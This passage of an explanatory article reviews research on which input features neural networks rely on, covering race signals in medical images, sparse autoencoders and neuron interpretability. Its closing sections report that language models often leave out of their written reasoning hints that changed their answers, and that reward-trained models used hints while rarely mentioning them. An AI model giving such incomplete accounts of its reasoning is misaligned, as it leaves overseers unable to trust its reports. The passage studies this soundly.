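When Gichoya and colleagues covered the areas that saliency maps highlighted, AUROC for predicting race fell but remained at 0.67 or above, so a marker in one corner can't be the whole explanation.

They also filtered the X-rays to keep either only broad areas of light and dark or only fine detail. Networks trained on either kind of image still predicted race well, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the fine-detail images were X-rays. Shrinking the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left AUROC above 0.95, and some signal remained at 4 by 4 pixels.

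These experiments fall into two groups that are easy to confuse. The researchers trained new networks on the filtered images and the single squares, so those results show that those parts of the image are informative. They gave the covered images to a network trained on intact X-rays, which tests what that network depends on. When they gave such a network blurred images, its AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.72. Blurring removes fine detail, much as the first filter does, so this network may have depended on fine detail that other networks can do without, though the blur and the filter may have differed in strength. Retraining also makes it hard to rule out a candidate such as bone, because the new network may use a substitute, as the networks that predicted diet from knee X-rays did.

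Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible for the result, whether by location, level of detail, anatomy or disease, but they say a combination of features may be partly responsible.

### Later explanations

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) calculated the percentage of pixels that had each shade of grey in each of 298,827 X-rays. These percentages contain no information about shapes or locations, because shuffling an X-ray's pixels would leave them unchanged. Using only these percentages, a model built from decision trees still predicted whether a patient was Black with an AUROC of 0.77.

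This helps explain why the signal seemed to be everywhere, since a difference in the mix of greys could show up in many parts of an image. It is only a partial explanation, because 0.77 is well below what networks achieve with the whole X-ray. It also doesn't explain why the greys differ, since they depend on the patient's body as well as the machine, the exposure and the image-processing software.

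Gichoya and colleagues had thought such technical differences an unlikely explanation. In two of their collections, all patients were X-rayed in the same locations by the same processes, and race prediction still worked when they used data from a single type of machine or a single hospital. But staff can use the same machine differently for different patients. Suppose staff take a certain X-ray view for 60% of the patients in one group and 40% of those in another. The view alone would then predict the group with an AUROC of 0.60, even if the bodies looked identical.

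Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way staff take X-rays contributes to race prediction. The view, such as from the front or the side, was a major factor. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had found that models wrongly declare patients healthy more often in under-served groups. Lotter found that correcting for how the X-rays were taken reduced this bias. So designers may be able to reduce a harm associated with race without knowing everything that makes race predictable.

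*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) found that race prediction from heart ultrasound videos could come largely from other patient characteristics. The study trained networks on videos from two hospital systems in California. The networks predicted sex well, but one trained on Stanford videos predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.71 at the other system, Cedars-Sinai.

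Duffy and colleagues then changed the mix of men and women in the training data. When half the patients in each racial group were men, the AUROC for distinguishing White patients from the others was 0.57. As they made the White group more male and the other group more female, AUROC rose towards 0.84, about the same as for predicting sex. When all the White patients were men and all the others were women, a network could get every race label right by recognising sex. Doing the same with age raised AUROC to 0.85. By contrast, changing the racial mix hardly affected how well networks predicted age or sex.

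This shows how a network could predict race without any feature specific to race. But it can't fully explain the chest X-ray results, because age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.65. Ultrasound videos may contain less information about race, or chest X-rays may contain other confounders that nobody has measured.

In heart MRI, researchers have at least located the signal, which comes mostly from outside the heart. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, matched 218 Black and 218 White participants in a British study by age and sex. All had been scanned in the same town on the same type of machine. Networks identified their race from whole images with 96% accuracy. Cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced accuracy to 55%, close to guessing, while blurring the heart and keeping the rest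 gave 91%.

Saliency maps were consistent with this. Only 6% of test images had their highest scores on the heart. In 42%, the highest scores were on other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, and in 50% they were on image artefacts, such as faint echoes of the skin and fat. The cropping is better evidence, because such maps often highlight whatever stands out. Neither result shows exactly what differs in the fat or the artefacts. The Black participants had a slightly higher average body-mass index (28.6 compared with 26.9), which may explain some of the difference.

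Researchers can now name several contributors to race prediction, including the mix of greys, the view, and differences in age, sex and disease. These overlap, so adding up their AUROCs wouldn't show how much remains unexplained. No list of named features yet predicts race from chest X-rays as well as the networks do. These studies also don't establish which of the features Gichoya and colleagues' original networks used.

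### Does a diagnostic model use the signal?

Researchers trained the networks described so far to predict race, but hospitals are more interested in networks that detect disease. According to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, US regulators had approved 882 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology.

Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race. Its AUROC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. They inferred that diagnostic networks are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

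Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that this doesn't follow. For example, a network might compute two internal numbers, a and b, and use their sum as its score for disease, while a − b happens to indicate the patient's race.

| Patient | a | b | Disease score, a + b | Race signal, a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
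| First | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

A new last layer can decode race perfectly from the network by computing a − b. But the disease score depends only on a + b and is the same for both patients, so the race signal doesn't affect the diagnosis.

Glocker and colleagues tested the method on three networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. One had learned to detect disease only from X-rays of White patients. Another had learned only from ordinary photographs, which it was trained to classify. The third had random parameters and no training. The table gives the AUROC for race after the researchers trained a new last layer on each network.

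| Frozen network | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Not trained | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on photographs did as well as the diagnostic ones, so most of the result seems to come from the X-rays and the new last layer. This removes the evidence that the diagnostic network had learned to recognise race, but it doesn't prove that its diagnoses are independent of race.

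Glocker and colleagues found that a diagnostic network wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% of Black patients in the Stanford collection who had one, compared with 20% of White patients. But the groups differed in age and in how common each disease was. After the researchers resampled the test patients to even out these differences, the rate was 20% in both groups. The network detected fluid around the lungs in 71% of Black patients who had it, compared with 77% of White patients, and this difference remained after resampling.

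Glocker and colleagues also looked for the directions in which the network's internal numbers varied most. Disease varied mainly along one direction, and race showed no obvious pattern along it, although statistical tests showed some association between race and the network's outputs. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warn that they could have missed a weak effect.

Other studies have found more reason for concern. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) reports that the features a foundation model (a large network that developers adapt to many tasks) used to detect disease differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients. An MIT article republished by Everyday AI reports that the models that predict demographics most accurately also have the largest differences in performance between groups. We would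 expect this if the models used race as a shortcut, but the models compared may also differ in other ways.

### Removing the signal from inside the model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to remove the race signal and see whether diagnosis suffered. They ran 230,697 chest X-rays through six frozen networks and recorded the internal numbers. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers to detect each of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. Then they subtracted whatever part of the numbers a linear formula could predict from the patient's race, and trained the classifier again. If an internal number averages 5 in one group and 3 in the other, for example, the subtraction brings the two averages together. Their measure is

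loss from removal = AUROC before − AUROC after

They did this for 24 characteristics, including sex and various diseases.

| Characteristic | AUROC for predicting it | Average loss from removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to predict but had almost no effect on diagnosis. Heart failure was harder to predict but affected diagnosis much more, probably because it causes changes that radiologists also look for, such as an enlarged heart.

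The average difference in AUROC between the best and worst racial groups was 0.071 before the researchers removed race and 0.070 afterwards. So unequal performance isn't good evidence that a model uses race either. Kim and colleagues suggest that performance differs mostly because the findings vary between groups in how common they are and how they look, and because of chance variation in the smaller groups.

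The experiment has two important limits. First, the removal was incomplete. A small neural network could still predict race from the remaining numbers with an AUROC of 0.91, and a more flexible classifier might use that signal. In a further test with a method that removes nonlinear patterns, race and sex still mattered least of the five characteristics tested. Second, Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so the original one may still have used the race signal.

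Designers can also alter the X-rays before training. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) compared a standard diagnostic network with networks trained on X-rays that were either cropped to a box around the lungs or blacked out everywhere outside the lungs. They predicted race from the frozen networks, as in the experiments above. The table gives results for X-rays from a hospital not used in training.

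| X-rays | AUROC for race | AUROC for disease | Average difference in disease AUROC between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Outside of the lungs blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it made race harder to predict and hardly affected diagnosis. But the benefit is small and didn't appear at the hospital that supplied the training data. Blacking out the surroundings made race hardest to predict but didn't make performance more equal. Given Glocker and colleagues' results, we can't tell from the figures for race whether any of these networks used race.

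A direct test would be to change only the race signal in an X-ray and see whether the model's diagnosis changed, but nobody can make that edit by hand without knowing what the signal is.

### Letting a generator make the edit

A generative model can learn from examples how two groups of images differ, without anyone describing the difference first. DeGrave and colleagues (2023) used this idea to study networks that detect skin cancer. They generated pairs of images that looked alike but that a network classified differently, and asked dermatologists to describe what had changed. The dermatologists identified some features that they use themselves, such as darker pigmentation, and some that should not matter, such as the texture of the surrounding skin. Oran Lang and colleagues (2024) had a panel of experts review generated changes to eye photographs and chest X-rays. The panel found known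 signs of disease, confounders, and some new features that seemed medically plausible. Such descriptions are hypotheses, because the experts may notice the most visible change while the network responds to a different one.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, built a tool that edits a real chest X-ray to add a disease the user types in. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 such images realistic. For six of the eight conditions tested, the requested disease was present in 89% to 99% of the images.

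Cooke and colleagues then ran four existing diagnostic models on X-rays before and after adding one disease. The models often raised their estimates for other diseases too. In one model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the estimates for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another.

But the tool often added more than the user requested. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of images where the tool was supposed to add fluid in the lungs, which is medically reasonable because heart disease often causes it. They also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of images for each of the other conditions. So if a model reports an enlarged heart after a user has added pneumonia, it may be right. These extra changes are less likely to explain why adding a lung mass raised the estimates for every other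 disease. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may also make changes too subtle for a radiologist to see, and a network might respond to those.

They also trained a new model on a mixture of real and altered X-rays. It responded less to unrelated diseases, and in tests on other hospitals' X-rays it detected five of six conditions better than a model trained only on real ones. But it tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. Each altered X-ray had only one added disease, so the model had apparently learned a new shortcut from the training data.

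### Changing the race signal

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, used a generator to change the race signal itself. The method works as follows:

1. A network compresses an X-ray into a shorter list of numbers.
2. A second network shifts these numbers until they no longer predict the patient's race.
3. A generator turns the shifted numbers back into an X-ray, using a race label that the experimenters choose.
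4. The diagnostic model examines the versions generated with different labels, and a statistical test checks whether its answers change.

The edit appears to work. A network distinguished White from Black patients in real X-rays with an AUROC of 0.98, but this fell to 0.56 when the researchers replaced the White patients' X-rays with versions converted to "Black". Networks trained to distinguish real X-rays from converted ones reached only 0.54 to 0.58, so the generator left few obvious traces.

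Ma and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they could calculate whether changing the attribute changed a model's answers. They classed a model as biased if fewer than 80% of its answers stayed the same after the change. The method flagged 96.1% of the biased models and 22.0% of the others. Among diagnostic models for two collections of real chest X-rays, it flagged about 96% of those classed as biased and about 15% of the rest.

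The results on real X-rays are weaker evidence than they appear. Nobody can observe how an X-ray would look if only the patient's race were different, so Ma and colleagues used the same generator's representation of the X-rays to decide which models were biased. If the generator is wrong, the test and the standard for judging it may be wrong in the same way. The false alarms are also hard to interpret, because a model whose answers change in 10% of cases counts as unbiased here, although flagging it would be reasonable.

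The main concern is that the generator may change more than the race signal, because it learns from X-rays of patients who also differ in other ways. In the Stanford collection, for example, Glocker and colleagues found that Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the others. If the generator makes a patient look younger when it changes the label to "Black", a diagnostic model may lower its estimate of heart disease for a good medical reason. The test would then flag a model that uses age and ignores race.

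The checks on the generator can't rule this out. They measure how closely a converted X-ray resembles real X-rays from the other group, and changing the apparent age as well would make the resemblance closer. The check for visible traces used only healthy patients, so it can't show whether the generator alters signs of disease. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a diagnostic model might mistake an artefact for disease, and they recommend that radiologists inspect the altered images. Radiologists could notice an enlarged heart, but they can't check whether the generator has changed only the race signal, because they can't see that signal.

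## Evidence from a model's internals and from its own explanations

Most of the experiments described so far can only test a feature that somebody has already proposed. Researchers inspect a model's activations in the hope of discovering features that nobody thought to test. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers might find such features mentioned there too.

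### Splitting activations into candidate features

The simplest candidates are single neurons, the units of the network that each compute one activation. Researchers work out what a neuron responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most. But a neuron may respond to several things. Suppose a bird classifier has two neurons, whose activations are (2, 1) for a patch of sea and (0, 1) for a patch of wing. The second neuron responds equally to both, so researchers can't tell from its activation which one is present.

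A concept vector is a pattern of activations across several neurons. In this example the patterns are sea = (2, 1) and wing = (0, 1), and a picture's activations are a mixture of them:

(4, 5) = 2 × sea + 3 × wing

Non-negative matrix factorisation finds such patterns automatically. It takes the activations for many image patches and finds a small number of patterns that, when added together in amounts of zero or more, approximately reproduce those activations.

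A sparse autoencoder is a small second network with a similar purpose, but it usually produces many more candidate features than the layer has neurons. It converts the activations h into a long list of numbers z, then tries to reconstruct h from z:

z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)
ĥ = W₂z + b₂

During training, it adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to lower the loss

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most of the numbers in z to zero, so each input activates only a few. Each position in z is a candidate feature.

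These methods produce candidates without names. To name one, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most and describes what they have in common, which is easy to get wrong. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature from the language model Llama 3.1 8B that GPT-4o-mini described as marking passages about the key attributes of things. The examples included two property advertisements, but the feature responded to the double asterisks that make words bold in Markdown, a simple text-formatting code.

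One way to check a description of a neuron is to predict the neuron's activations from it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe neurons in a Qwen language model, then gave the descriptions to a second model. The second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text. This is a fairly easy test, since even a rough description would rule out most random text. In a harder test, the second model predicted the activation word by word in places where the neuron was highly active. Replacing the neuron's activations with these predictions undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

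### Finding a shortcut from a network's mistakes

A layer can have thousands of candidate features, and most of them may be harmless. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, propose a way to pick out likely shortcuts. Their main example is Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a network can use the background as a shortcut. The method works as follows:

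1. The researchers take pictures from outside the training set that the network classifies as waterbirds, cut them into patches, and use non-negative matrix factorisation to find ten concept vectors. They do the same for landbirds.
2. For each picture that the network gets wrong, they use the gradient to change the activations in the direction that favours the right answer. They record which concepts this change adds or removes.
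3. They subtract the highest-scoring concepts from the network's activations.
4. They measure whether the network's accuracy improves.

The second step relies on a guess about why mistakes happen. A waterbird that the network mistakes for a landbird still has the body of a waterbird, so what is missing is probably the water. A landbird that the network mistakes for a waterbird probably has water behind it. A concept's score for the class "waterbird" is

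score = ½ × (share of missed waterbirds where the change adds the concept + share of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds where it removes the concept)

If the change adds the sea concept for 80% of the missed waterbirds and removes it for 60% of the mistaken landbirds, the score is 0.7. Vitry and colleagues suppress every concept that scores above 0.55. They need to know which kind of bird each picture shows, but nobody has to label the backgrounds or suspect that they matter.

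They also tested a network that predicts whether people in portraits have blond hair, where gender was the shortcut. The table gives the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of answer and shortcut.

| Task and shortcut | Before | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird; background | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Blond or not; gender | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

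The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the network depended on the flagged concepts, because suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts did not help. An automatic labeller described the patches for the flagged concepts with words such as "bamboo" and "sea", which would point a user towards the background.

The comparison is less certain for the portraits, because the results of suppressing random concepts varied widely between runs. A typical concept flagged for "blond" had labels such as "human hair". Vitry and colleagues think it reflects the length or shape of the hair, which would make it a partial substitute for gender. But someone who saw "human hair" flagged in a hair colour classifier might conclude that nothing was wrong.

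The method did worse on handwritten digits where each digit usually had its own colour. Suppressing the flagged concepts lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on which pictures the researchers used to find the concepts. The researchers suggest that the network's activations for colour and shape overlapped, so removing one damaged the other.

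The method also raised false alarms, flagging one or two concepts on average in networks trained on digits whose colours were uninformative, compared with about three to six in networks trained with the shortcut. Vitry and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't invent shortcuts, because the falsely flagged concepts had almost no association with colour. A user could not have checked this without knowing that colour was the possible shortcut.

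The method also depends on the network making mistakes. If every X-ray with a hospital's marker shows pneumonia and every X-ray without it shows healthy lungs, a network that relies on the marker will make few mistakes for the method to use.

### Neurons that respond to a coloured patch

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for a shortcut in single neurons. They trained networks to recognise skin cancer using a collection of pictures in which nearly half of the harmless lesions, but none of the cancers, appear with a coloured patch. A ResNet-18 recognised 57% of cancers in pictures without a patch, but only 37% in pictures where the researchers had inserted one.

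Each neuron in the last layer received a score equal to the share of its saliency map that fell on the patch. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.8, and disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on cancers with a patch from 37% to only 40%. Retraining the network's final classification step on data in which the patch is uninformative raised accuracy for the worst group to 71%, but the neurons' average score hardly changed (0.40 before and 0.39 after). So most of the improvement came from changing how the network combined its neurons, not from removing those that responded to patches.

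Le and colleagues also removed connections throughout the network that it needed only for harmless lesions with patches. This lowered accuracy on cancers without patches from 57% to 49%, so those connections must also have helped to recognise cancer.

A vision transformer depended on the patch even more than the ResNet did. Its accuracy on cancers with a patch was 16%, yet its neurons scored only 0.23 on average, and the researchers could not find a clear set of patch neurons. Anyone who judged dependence by such neurons would have suspected the ResNet more. The scores are also uncertain, because they come from saliency maps, which tend to highlight whatever stands out.

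Sparse autoencoders may separate the patch from other features better than single neurons do. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues trained one on the last layer of a ResNet-50 that classified pictures from the same source. They then set to zero the 1% of the autoencoder's features that correlated most closely with the patch. Accuracy on cancers with a patch rose from 33.5% to 74.9%, a much larger gain than Le and colleagues got by disconnecting neurons, though the two studies also used different networks and chose what to remove in different ways. With AlexNet, an older network, accuracy rose only from 38.6% to 52.8%. The researchers needed as few as 25 pictures from each combination of diagnosis and patch, but somebody had to label the patches, so the method can't discover a shortcut that people don't already know about.

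### Sparse autoencoders in reward models

Reward models score answers in the training of language models, and experiments with edited answers had already shown that they favour structured answers. Sun and colleagues looked for the internal features behind a similar preference in six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used Markdown formatting. They selected the ten sparse-autoencoder features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, set them to zero, and tested how often the reward models preferred the right answer. The table gives averages over the six models.

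| Which answer has more formatting? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Accuracy rose where formatting had been misleading and fell where it had helped, as expected if the ten features made the models favour formatting. But the gap between the top and bottom rows shrank only from 41.9 to 29.5 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from other differences, such as length. The search also covered only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders were trained on the original language model and reconstructed the reward models' later layers poorly.

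The same features can matter to different degrees in different models. Sun and colleagues found features in one reward model, Skywork, and suppressed them in another, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% when the wrong answer had more formatting, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% when the right answer had more. Tulu now did slightly better when the right answer had less formatting, so the intervention had overcorrected.

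These experiments tested a feature chosen in advance, formatting. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to search for features without naming them first. GPT-4o reworded pairs of answers, keeping the meaning, until a reward model reversed its preference. The study then measured how well a classifier could distinguish the reworded pairs from the originals. For one Llama-based reward model and a dataset about harmless answers, the classifier's accuracy was 94.6% with sparse-autoencoder features and 50.9% with raw activations, compared with about 50% for guessing.

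The autoencoder made some effect of the rewording easier to detect, but the classifier may have recognised GPT-4o's style rather than whatever reversed the preference. A better comparison would use rewordings that left the preference unchanged. Suppressing the features most activated by the rewording restored the right preference in only 29.5% of the reworded pairs and reversed the preference in 14.2% of the original pairs, so those features probably don't fully explain the reversals.

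### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) noted that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more features than neurons stores several unrelated features in the same neuron.

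*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this explanation is mostly wrong. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures develop from a single concept. For example, a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one thing.

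Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is simple, but the inputs that activate it have little in common. Finding out which input features a model depends on still requires identifying those inputs, and an automatic description of when this neuron activates did not mention John.

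*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, so an explanation in terms of neurons need not involve more parts. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model raised its loss by only 2.9%. But explanations in terms of neurons can still involve more parts as models grow, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which repeated this kind of test on 23 open models. With the same limit on the loss, the share of neurons that a Gemma 3 model needs for each word or word fragment falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. However, the largest model has so many more neurons in total that it needs about twenty times as many for each word or fragment, and anyone explaining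 one output has to examine them all.

Neurons in older networks may be harder to understand. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that AlexNet's neurons give less complete and less understandable explanations than its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. AlexNet dates from 2012, and Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in another early network, Inception v1, to architectural faults that later designs fixed. Both findings could therefore be right.

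The dispute matters less for shortcuts than it may seem. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons have several unrelated roles, and they describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A rare role like this could be the shortcut someone is looking for. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one reason to study models' internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description based on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

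In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a language model before and after further training. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that nobody had described, including in models produced by subliminal learning. It requires access to the earlier version, so it can show what the further training changed but not which features the earlier model already depended on.

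### Why a named feature still needs an intervention

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard statistical analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers deliberately made very many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that studies of neural networks have the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

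A model can contain information that it doesn't use, because even an untrained network passes on much of the information in its input, as Glocker and colleagues found with patients' race. A feature that activates on every hospital marker may also reflect only that markers look alike. To show that the model depends on the feature, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes, preferably comparing the result with that of an equally large change to random features, as Vitry and colleagues did.

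When researchers suppress a concept inside a network and the output changes, they have shown only that the output depends on something inside the network. The name they gave the concept is a separate claim about the input. If suppressing a "hair length" concept changes a blond-hair classifier's answers, the concept may still represent the way light falls on long hair. Researchers can test the name by lengthening the hair in a picture without changing its colour and checking whether the concept's activation and the answer both change.

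Méloux and colleagues add that even analyses based on interventions can give plausible explanations of random networks. Each neuron in a random network has some effect on the output, so finding an effect is not enough to support an explanation. They recommend testing an explanation against specific alternatives. For a shortcut, researchers could compare the network with one that had no reason to learn it, as in the experiments with planted cues.

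### Features that a decomposition leaves out

When a search turns up no shortcut, the decomposition may simply have missed it. Sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation try to reproduce the activations accurately, which is different from finding what matters to the output. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ = 10a and h₂ = 0.1b, where a and b are unrelated features that are each 1 or −1. The network's output is

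h₁ + 100h₂ = 10a + 10b

The output depends equally on a and b, but leaving out b adds only 0.01 to the average squared reconstruction error, while leaving out a adds 100. A decomposition that captured only a would reproduce 99.99% of the variation in the activations but miss half of what determines the output.

Researchers can reduce this problem by inserting the reconstructed activations into the model and measuring how much worse it performs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Researchers often made this damage look minor by reporting it as a small rise in the loss. Bushnaq points out that an autoencoder could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and still raise the loss by only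 a small fraction of a unit. Newer autoencoders may do better, but a small average rise in loss still can't show that an autoencoder captured a particular feature.

In the coloured-digit experiment, Vitry and colleagues missed the usual colour of the digit 9, which was grey. They never found a concept for it in ten repetitions with each kind of test data. They suggest that the network treats grey as the default and barely represents it. If so, the network may answer "9" because other colours are absent, and a list of features present in the activations would not include that absence.

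The method may also miss features that are too spread out. Vitry and colleagues cut pictures into small patches, and suspect this kept them from finding a single concept for gender, because signs of gender occur all over a face. They found separate concepts for lips, eye make-up, hairlines and hair instead. Someone who didn't already know that gender was the shortcut would have had to work out what these have in common.

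### Adding a hint to a question

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit parts of the input that affected the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The cues systematically changed models' answers but were not mentioned in the written reasoning.

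The usual version of the test has three steps. The experimenters ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. They keep only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Among these, they count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint:

acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all changed answers)

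Suppose a model answers B to 100 questions and switches to C on 20 of them when the prompt says that a professor favours C. If its reasoning acknowledges the professor's opinion in 5 of those 20 cases, its acknowledgement rate is 25%. A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues used six types of hint and found overall rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 academic questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did. All these models date from early 2026 or before, so the figures may not apply to the newest ones.

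The acknowledgment rate also varied with the type of hint. It was lowest, at 35.5%, for consistency hints, which present an option as the model's own earlier answer, and 53.9% for hints that present an option as the opinion of a user or an expert. Young had expected the lowest rates for answers hidden in the question's metadata or in grading code. One possible explanation is that a leaked answer is unusual enough to prompt a comment, while an earlier answer is an ordinary part of a conversation. Young also describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logical puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

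Small differences between these rates mean little, because it is hard to judge whether a text acknowledges a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about someone's opinion, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than by chance. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 39.7% and 89.9%. But the models changed their answers on different questions, so part of the gap may reflect which hints influenced each model.

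### Reasoning text and final answers

Some models produce a long reasoning text followed by a shorter answer for the user. Young searched both for keywords related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. A person who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint, even when the reasoning mentions it.

Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress mention of it in their answers, but the keyword counts don't establish this. Short answers may omit the hint just because of their length. A keyword can also appear in a sentence that mentions the hint but denies its influence, such as "the professor prefers C, but I should work it out myself".

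Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Chen and colleagues trained models in a setting where using hints earned a higher reward. The models used the hints more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

One can object that leaving something out is different from misreporting it. Suppose a hint favours option C and leads the model to examine C more closely. The model then writes out an argument for C and answers C because of that argument. The text accurately describes how the model got from the argument to the answer, although it omits the hint that prompted the argument.

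Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing that reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut off chains of reasoning partway or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answer changed. The effect varied considerably between tasks. Where it is large, the reasoning influenced the answer and was not just made up afterwards, even if it never mentions the hint. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) argue that incomplete reasoning can still be very useful for detecting bad behaviour.

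But these points don't help someone who wants to know which parts of the input the answer depends on. In the example, the hint led to the argument and the argument led to the answer, so the answer depends on both. Someone reading the reasoning would see the argument but have no reason to suspect the hint. Checking the argument for errors might not reveal the hint's influence either, since a model can often find a plausible argument for a wrong option.

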